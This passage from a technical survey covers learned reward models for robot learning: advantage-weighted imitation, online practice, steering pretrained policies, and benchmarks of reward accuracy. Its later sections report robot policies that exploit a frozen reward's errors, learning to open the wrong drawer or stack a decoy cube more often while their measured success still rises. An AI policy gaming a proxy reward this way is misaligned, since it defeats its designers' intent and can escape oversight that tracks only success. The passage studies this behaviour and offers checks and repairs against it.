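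The third network is the policy, which copies recorded actions with weights that depend on their *advantage* $A=Q(s,a)-V(s)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=-\exp(A/\beta)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

In this loss, $\beta$ is a temperature. The two actions in the example have advantages of 3 and −7, so with $\beta = 2$ the policy copies the better one about 150 times as strongly as the worse one. This is still weighted imitation, but the weights now reflect long-term consequences.

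Liang and colleagues used IQL to compare three rewards on a low-cost arm that was absent from ROBOMETER's training data: ROBOMETER's reward, RoboReward's scores, and a sparse reward. For the first task, putting bread in an oven, they had 30 successful and 45 failed recordings. For the second, putting a red bowl on a blue plate on a cluttered table, they had 20 successes and 15 failures for each of three tasks in the same scene, including the bowl task. Averaged over the two tasks, ROBOMETER's reward gave 2.4 times the success rate of the better alternative.

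Of the discounts tried for each reward (0.9, 0.95 and 0.99), ROBOMETER's reward did best with 0.9. At 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its value, so a sparse reward has almost no effect on early actions. A dense reward can credit those actions within a few steps. The lower discount also makes the estimates less noisy because they depend less on the distant future.

Rewarding the level of progress is less risky in offline training than during practice, because an offline policy can learn to hover near the goal only if some recordings show hovering. A robot that practises can discover it by trial and error.

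### Asking for better-than-usual actions

Amin and colleagues trained π*0.6 with RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), which also calculates advantages but gives them to the policy as an input.

Its reward needs no progress model. Each step costs one point, success ends the attempt, and failure adds a large penalty. A value function learns from the robot's own recorded outcomes to predict the total from any situation. The advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps is

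$$A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}r_{t+k}+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value at the start is −100, meaning the robot is expected to need 100 steps. If the value is −30 after 50 steps, the advantage is $-50-30+100=20$, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. If it fumbles and the value is −80 instead, the advantage is −30.

The software marks an action as positive if it is a human correction or its advantage exceeds a threshold, and as negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot runs, this input is always set to positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that did better than usual. Bad actions don't have to be discarded, because the policy learns from them what the negative mark means.

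The laundry, box and espresso results came from this method, and Amin and colleagues also ran an espresso-making policy for 13 hours.

Liang and colleagues note in their survey that RECAP's value function describes the policy that collected the data. Unlike a frozen progress model, it can therefore learn to give a grasp a lower value if this particular robot usually drops the cup after grasping it that way. The value function needs retraining with new outcome labels each time the policy changes, but the reward itself stays fixed, so this isn't online retraining of the reward.

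### Practising on a frozen reward: ReWiND

In online learning, the policy makes new attempts, receives scores for them and changes its behaviour to score higher. This is the hardest setting for a frozen reward model, because the policy's behaviour determines which situations the model has to score.

ReWiND starts with offline learning so that the robot doesn't begin with random movements. Zhang and colleagues label the demonstrations with the learned reward and the final bonus, then train a policy on them with IQL. For a new task, they give this policy a new instruction and let the robot practise.

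The online algorithm is a version of *soft actor-critic* (SAC). Several networks called critics learn to predict future reward using data from past attempts, and the policy shifts towards actions for which they predict high reward. For the first few thousand steps, the pretrained policy only collects data, so the critics can learn from its attempts before their estimates start to change the policy.

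After online learning, the policies reached 79% success on eight unseen Meta-World tasks. This figure is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. Zhang and colleagues ran online learning three times on each task, and each run lasted 100,000 steps, or at least 780 attempts. They chose the eight tasks because the pretrained policy already behaved sensibly on them, even if it rarely succeeded, so the tasks were not a random sample.

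The real robot needed several changes. Standard SAC adds a reward for varied behaviour, which soon made the arms move almost at random. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a penalty for straying from the pretrained policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[Q-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pretrained}}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\alpha$ was 10 or 20 depending on the task. With a weaker penalty, the robot sometimes learned a poor solution, such as pushing a cup with its arm instead of picking it up.

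Few attempts succeeded, so a quarter of every training batch was reserved for successful ones. Another quarter came from failed attempts and half from the demonstrations. The policy trained while an older copy of it controlled the arms, which nearly doubled the number of attempts per hour.

With these changes, an hour of practice per task produced the rise from 12% to 68% on the real arms. Two of the five tasks, separating two cups and folding a towel, were training tasks, and the other three were new only in the loose sense discussed earlier. The experiment shows that a frozen reward can guide practice on physical robots, but mostly for variations on tasks the robot has seen.

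### Steering a pretrained policy

ReWiND's real-robot policy has only 1.5 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 200 local demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues expected a large pretrained policy to work better but considered fine-tuning one during practice too slow. In the ROBOMETER experiments, Liang and colleagues avoided this delay by leaving their large pretrained policy unchanged.

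The experiments used DSRL, a method for steering policies that turn random noise into actions. The large policy, π0, normally draws this noise at random, and different noise leads to different movements. DSRL trains a small network to choose the noise instead. The network receives camera features, the joint positions and π0's internal representation of the scene, and it learns which noise leads to high reward using SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

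The first task was to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. At first, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials and often failed because the gripper hit the rack. After at most 45 minutes of practice with ROBOMETER's reward, its success rate rose to 85%. With RoboReward's scores and the same steering method, it reached 55%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

The software also used ROBOMETER to detect success. It ended an attempt when ROBOMETER's predicted probability of success passed 0.6, or after 240 steps. During training, ROBOMETER detected 18 successes and raised no false alarms, while RoboReward detected 6 and raised 45 false alarms. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had moved something other than the bowl, and each false alarm ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake.

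The second experiment had two stages, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid. The reward model determined when the robot advanced, so a mistake in the first stage carried over to the second. Success rose from 20% to 70% with ROBOMETER and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The unsteered policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often classified this as finished, so the robot went on to the lid.

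A dense reward isn't necessary for every task, but it can still save time when a sparse reward is enough. Liang and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, which they chose because a sparse reward eventually leads to nearly 100% success. Policies rewarded by a ROBOMETER model trained only on simulated data needed between a quarter and half as much practice as those given the sparse reward. On a physical robot, a saving like this could cut four hours of practice to one.

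### What still needs a person

Both ReWiND and ROBOMETER relied on people to reset the scene after each attempt, such as by putting a bowl back in the rack. ReWiND's hour of practice on each task consists of 50,000 steps, or at least 200 attempts at 250 steps per attempt. The robot runs at 30 steps a second, so it moves for only about 28 minutes of that hour, and resets probably account for much of the rest.

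In ReWiND, a person signals when the robot has succeeded. ROBOMETER can do this instead, but an engineer still has to check that its success detector is reliable for the task. The survey by Liang and colleagues mentions Reward-DAgger, which uses a frozen ROBOMETER to determine when the robot should request help from a person.

The starting policy matters as much as the reward. Zhang and colleagues found that a policy's initial performance on a new task strongly predicted how well it would learn, and that ReWiND didn't help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task. If the robot wrongly reaches for the blue cup every time, the reward can give every attempt a low score, but the robot never tries anything that would score higher. On the real arms, they had the policy always carry out its preferred action, because random variation interfered with the way they smoothed its movements.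 This made it harder for the policy to stop repeating the wrong task.

The penalty for leaving the pretrained policy adds to the problem. It keeps a sensible policy from deteriorating, but it also makes a wrong one harder to correct. For example, if there are only two cups and the pretrained policy picks the orange one 1% of the time, always picking orange has a KL divergence of $\ln 100\approx4.6$, which reduces the reward by 46 points at $\alpha=10$. The reduction would be about 7 points if the pretrained policy picked each cup half the time.

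Steering probably has a similar limit. DSRL can favour the movements that π0 sometimes gets right, but if no choice of noise makes π0 reach for the orange cup, DSRL cannot learn the task even with a perfect reward. An engineer would then have to record a few demonstrations of the new task, which the learned reward was meant to make unnecessary.

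## How far a frozen reward can be trusted

When a paper calls a learned reward accurate, it may mean any of three things:

- The scores rise over the course of a successful video.
- The final scores put finished attempts in the right order.
- The scores stay right when a policy trains to raise them.

Most published tests measure the rise or the order. Training a policy on a frozen reward depends on the last claim, which is harder to meet because the policy produces more and more of whatever scores well, including behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

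### A clock gets a perfect score

Value-order correlation (VOC) measures only whether scores rise over time, so a program that reports only the elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000. The survey by Liang and colleagues includes this clock program as a control in its benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K (November 2026), and no real evaluator there matches its VOC. But the clock can't rank attempts, because it gives them all the same final score, and its score never falls when the robot loses progress.

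The benchmark contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies, so it shows failures that policies really make. Annotators marked when the robot completed part of a task and when it undid earlier work. Software turned these marks into a reference score that can fall as well as rise. Liang and colleagues then compared the direction of each evaluator's score with that of the reference, one second at a time.

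The reference fell in only 9.8% of the steps where it changed, so a program that always answers "rising" is right nine times out of ten. Falls therefore need a measure of their own. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of predicted falls that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real falls that the model predicts:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

RoboReward-4B has a precision of 0.209 and a recall of 0.044, which gives an F1 of about 0.07. The table compares it with the clock, ROBOMETER and three other evaluators. VLAC-Cut is a specialised model that marks where a robot gains and loses progress. GPT-6.1 Sol received the frames in order with a fixed prompt.

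| Evaluator | VOC | Kendall's tau | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| ROBOMETER | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

RoboReward does badly on falls partly because it has only five grades. Its score stayed the same in 73% of steps. Most specialised models instead fluctuated too much. While the robot was making progress, the median model predicted a fall about a quarter of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol raised few false alarms but missed three-quarters of the real falls.

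VOC remains useful as a first check, since a score that doesn't rise during successful attempts is unlikely to help a robot. But it only weakly predicts how well specialised models handle setbacks. Across 18 of these models, the rank correlation between VOC and the F1 for falls was 0.38, compared with 0.71 across seven general-purpose VLMs. Many of the specialised models learned from $t/T$ labels, which may explain why their scores can track elapsed time without tracking task progress.

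### When appearance and achievement differ

RRM-Bench-1K concentrates on four kinds of case that are rare in ordinary test sets or that those sets leave unlabelled:

- The robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as wiping a table and leaving the stain.
- It handles the wrong object, chooses the wrong destination or skips a required step.
- It achieves something and then loses it.
- It acts where the camera doesn't show enough to judge the result.

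The benchmark has 34 failed attempts with a missing effect or a broken instruction. Liang and colleagues measured the share of these failures that scored at least as high as the median complete success at the same task. The share was 3% (one attempt) for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for ROBOMETER. It was 50% for VLAC-Cut, even though VLAC-Cut was the best specialised model at detecting falls using one camera. A model can therefore detect many setbacks during an attempt and still misjudge how it ended.

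In one video of lost progress, a robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf off the table, which drops true progress to zero. Of the nine evaluators whose scores the survey plots for this video, five dropped to 0.05 or below, but two ended higher than before the accident.

Missing views cause a different problem. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing of the task, yet six of the seven general-purpose VLMs reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps when comparing consecutive images. None of the 27 evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive view, partly because the specialised models always output a number and the VLM prompt required a choice between progress and regress. A VLM might answer that it can't judge if the prompt allowed it to, but the benchmark didn't test this.

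Extra cameras help when a model can combine their views. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments, its F1 for falls rose from 0.348 with one view to 0.514 with three synchronised views.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

A benchmark of recordings can't measure how a policy responds to the reward's errors. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation against frozen rewards and used the simulator's state to record what the policies learned to do. The reward models received only camera images and the instruction.

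In the main task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The top drawer was already partly open. A failed attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot pulled the top drawer out by more than another 20 millimetres. The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

Each training run had 5,040 attempts. The main reward was ROBOMETER's estimated probability of success at the end of an attempt. As a control, Luo and colleagues ran the same training with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

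| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOMETER's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| ROBOMETER's published recipe for practice | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

In all five runs with ROBOMETER's success probability, and in three repeat runs, the robot succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer more often. Success rose from about 17% to 27%, by which point the robot was opening the wrong drawer in a quarter of its attempts. An engineer who monitored only success would have had no reason to stop.

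The published recipe subtracts 1 from the progress score at each step until ROBOMETER detects success. In a related drawer experiment, that detector accepted 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73% of real successes. It also accepted the failures earlier, on average, than the real successes. Because the penalties stop at detection, opening the wrong drawer usually earned more reward than opening the right one.

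ROBOMETER did much better on the real-robot bowl task in the paper by Liang and colleagues, with no false alarms during training. The drawers are harder because they look alike and open with the same motion. ROBOMETER's training did include videos paired with the wrong instruction, but those instructions came from different tasks. A model can learn to reject these mismatches without learning which of two similar objects an instruction refers to.

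A test by Luo and colleagues supports this explanation. They rescored 3,584 recorded attempts, changing the instructions but not the images. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, average scores fell to about 0.01. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60, the reverse of the correct order. The score depended strongly on the type of task but very little on which drawer the instruction named.

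The learned behaviour also carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-scale copy of the simulated cabinet and ran the policies on it without further training, in 120 trials per condition. The starting policy made wrong-object failures in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on ROBOMETER in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with ROBOMETER and to 20.0% with true completion. The size of the 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between ROBOMETER and true completion is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The trials also didn't test training a robot on ROBOMETER's reward in the real world.

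### Why a test of overall accuracy misses it

On the starting policy's attempts, ROBOMETER separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.850. This figure combines two very different comparisons. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress. The overall AUC is the weighted average

$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914\approx0.850$$

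ROBOMETER was good at distinguishing successes from attempts that achieved little (AUC 0.914), but barely better than chance at distinguishing them from attempts on the wrong drawer (0.539). The easy comparisons were five times as common, so they dominated the overall AUC and obscured the poor performance on the difficult ones. On a second drawer layout, where the starting policy had already trained on learned rewards, ROBOMETER ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not, yet its overall AUC was still 0.813.

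### Why training increases the mistake

A reward can increase a mistake even if it scores that mistake below success. The reason follows from a standard training objective, which rewards high scores but penalises a policy $\pi$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)-\beta\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the previous section, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. The probabilities $\pi(\tau)$ must add up to 1, which introduces a constant $\mu$. Setting the derivative for each attempt $\tau$ to zero gives

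$$r(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}-\beta-\mu=0$$

and therefore

$$\pi(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,\exp\bigl(r(\tau)/\beta\bigr)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy under this objective is the starting policy with every attempt reweighted by the exponential of its score.

In an invented example, every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score. With $\beta=0.5$, a success has weight $e^{0.8/0.5}=4.95$.

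| Outcome | Share at the start | Score | Weight at $\beta=0.5$ | New share at $\beta=0.5$ | New share at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 40% | 69% |
| Wrong object | 15% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 27% | 31% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 32% | 0.2% |

Success doubles and wrong-object failures nearly double because both replace attempts that scored much lower. The average score at the start is about 0.34. Under light training (a large $\beta$), an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average, so wrong-object failures can increase without outscoring successes.

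Even with stronger training, the wrong-object share is 31% at $\beta=0.1$ and drops below 1% only when $\beta$ is near 0.01. That drop depends on every success scoring slightly higher than every wrong-object failure. Real scores overlap, and if most of the very highest scores go to wrong-object failures, strong training will favour them over successes.

Luo and colleagues also observed this in a set-up that resembles DSRL. Training left the policy unchanged and only chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. In one run with ROBOMETER's reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. With true completion as the reward, the same set-up reached 54 successes.

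The formula is less exact when training changes the whole policy, because reweighting can't produce behaviour that was absent at the start. It predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. For the drawer task with ROBOMETER, the formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, while the measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For another reward, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points.

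### Predictions made before training

A second task let Luo and colleagues test the explanation in advance. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy usually chose a cube by its position rather than its colour, so when it stacked the decoy, it mostly did so instead of stacking the target. The test therefore depended on which of these two outcomes scored higher.

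With a nearly red decoy, ROBOMETER gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube stood in the second position. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on these scores would increase wrong-object stacks only if the decoy stood there. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% with the decoy in the second position and fell from 18% to zero when the two cubes were swapped. Training on true success eliminated wrong-object stacks in both arrangements.

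A third arrangement kept the target in the first position but alternated between the nearly red decoy and a blue one. ROBOMETER's scores for the two decoys favoured different positions. Because the policy chose positions the same way with both decoys, Luo and colleagues combined the scores and predicted that training would favour the target. Wrong-object stacks again fell to zero. Using only the scores for the nearly red decoy, they would have predicted the opposite, so a correct prediction depended on knowing how the policy chose positions.

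### A check before training

These results lead to a check that an engineer can make before any practice:

1. Run the starting policy once on the set-ups used for evaluation.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

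In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine studies, flagging the reward in five and clearing it in four. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The evidence is narrow, however, because all nine studies used only the drawer and stacking tasks.

The last step requires some judgment about what to compare. In the main drawer study, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32. Comparing the failures with successes alone would have missed the fault in the reward, so they had to be compared with all attempts. That same comparison would have raised a false alarm in the stacking task. When the nearly red decoy stood in the harmless first position, stacking it still scored about 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts.

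The check also assumes that the engineer has thought of the mistake and that the starting policy already makes it. If the robot never touches the top drawer at first, there are no wrong-object scores to average, but the robot may still discover that drawer during practice. The rule is exact only for light training with a KL penalty. Without a simulator to label the attempts, a person has to watch a few hundred videos, which is manageable for one check but not for every attempt in every training run.

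### Repairing the reward

Keeping the policy close to its starting point doesn't correct an error in the reward. In the drawer runs with ROBOMETER, wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from that point, so stopping early would only have reduced them. Subtracting ROBOMETER's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the middle-drawer instruction made the ranking worse, because the model had already confused the two instructions.

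The repair that worked changes the images and leaves ROBOMETER unchanged. After each simulated attempt, software restores the recorded scene, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original position, and renders the frames again for ROBOMETER to score. If the robot opened the top drawer by mistake, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start, so the attempt looks as though it achieved nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes kept nearly the same score.

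Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9; training on true completion gave almost the same results. In the stacking arrangement where ROBOMETER had made wrong-object stacks more common, they disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back didn't help.

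A simpler rule gives no reward whenever an unnamed object moves. Training under this rule reduced successful drawer attempts from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre.

Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore any moment of an attempt, along with a list of the objects the instruction names. It therefore brings privileged state back into the reward's input, although the reward model still receives only images. It also assumes that the task doesn't require moving any object the instruction doesn't name. If a robot had to push a bottle aside to reach the cup, the re-rendered images wouldn't show that it had done so. Re-rendering could also hide damage. If the arm swept a wine glass off the table, re-rendering would put the glass back before the reward model scored the attempt.

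Luo and colleagues also trained a separate success classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labelled, then froze it before training the policies. On the second drawer layout, this classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by ROBOMETER's score worked equally well, so ROBOMETER added nothing measurable once a reliable success signal was available.

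### Would online retraining have prevented the failure?

Retraining the reward on the policy's new attempts could have taught it that opening the top drawer was wrong, but only if the data marked those attempts as failures. ROBOMETER could not have supplied those labels, since it classified most wrong-object failures as successes. Retraining on its own judgments might have made the error worse.

A person could label the attempts instead, which at ten seconds each would take 14 hours for all 5,040 attempts in one run. But if every label is correct, the labels can serve as the reward directly, without retraining the reward model. In the stacking experiments, a plain signal of true success was enough to remove wrong-object stacks. The stronger argument for retraining is that a reward model might learn to recognize true success from labels on a small share of the attempts, or turn the final labels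 into feedback on earlier steps.

Without such labels, an adversarial discriminator could learn to penalise opening the top drawer, because no demonstration would show that action. But every new task would need its own demonstrations.

The best direct evidence for updating a reward comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*. Their reward model, eVTA$_0$, estimates the probability that an attempt will eventually succeed:

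$$r_t=P(\text{success}\mid o_0,\dots,o_t)$$

The model learns from the policy's own attempts, each labeled a success or failure at the end. The training target is that label at the last step and, at every earlier step, the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the model makes after seeing one more frame. The final label gradually influences the estimates for earlier moments. During policy training, the reward is the estimated probability of success minus 1, which is never positive, so the robot can't gain by prolonging an attempt.

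Wu and colleagues then kept updating the reward model as the policy improved. On real robots, this raised overall success by 20% to 26% over the starting policies. In conditions unlike the training data, the gain was 35% to 36% over the starting policies and 15% to 20% over policies trained with a fixed eVTA$_0$.

Such a model could plausibly learn that pulling the top handle leads to failure, since every attempt that ended that way would be labeled a failure. But Wu and colleagues didn't test wrong-object failures, and nobody has yet compared a retrained reward with a frozen one on the drawer task.

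The success classifier provides the closest evidence for that task. Of its 384 labelled attempts, 288 came from policies during development, including some trained on learned rewards. Its data therefore contained the kinds of behaviour that training produces, but the classifier stayed frozen in the final runs. This suggests that one round of labelling after a trial run may be enough, at least when the new policy makes much the same mistakes. Continuous retraining would have a clearer advantage if the policy kept making new mistakes as it trained.

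### Choosing a use the reward can support

An engineer who cannot repair or retrain a reward may still be able to use it to filter recordings, because filtering only requires the reward to rank finished attempts well. On RRM-Bench-1K, 47% of randomly chosen attempts were complete successes, compared with 100% of the tenth that ROBOMETER scored highest and only 40% of the tenth that VLAC-8B scored highest.

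A filter that works well on one set of recordings can fail on another. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts from their second drawer layout by ROBOMETER's score, and 13 of the top 16 opened the wrong drawer. Keeping only the highest-scoring recordings is itself a form of optimisation. Someone should watch a sample of them before a policy is trained on the filtered set.

A score used to monitor a robot at work has to fall soon after something goes wrong, without falling so often that operators ignore it. A high VOC or a good final ranking doesn't show that a score can do this, and the low F1 scores for falls suggest that current models would either miss many problems or raise many false alarms. Deciding whether a person should step in also requires a forecast of whether the robot will recover by itself, which a progress score doesn't provide.

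Policy training tests the reward most severely, but some designs rely on it less than others. In the drawer experiments, ROBOMETER's score decided what counted as success. If the score had only been used for potential-based shaping, alongside a reliable success signal, its errors could not have made the wrong drawer the best choice. In ReWiND, a person triggers the large success bonus, so a robot that puts the wrong cup on the plate doesn't receive it.
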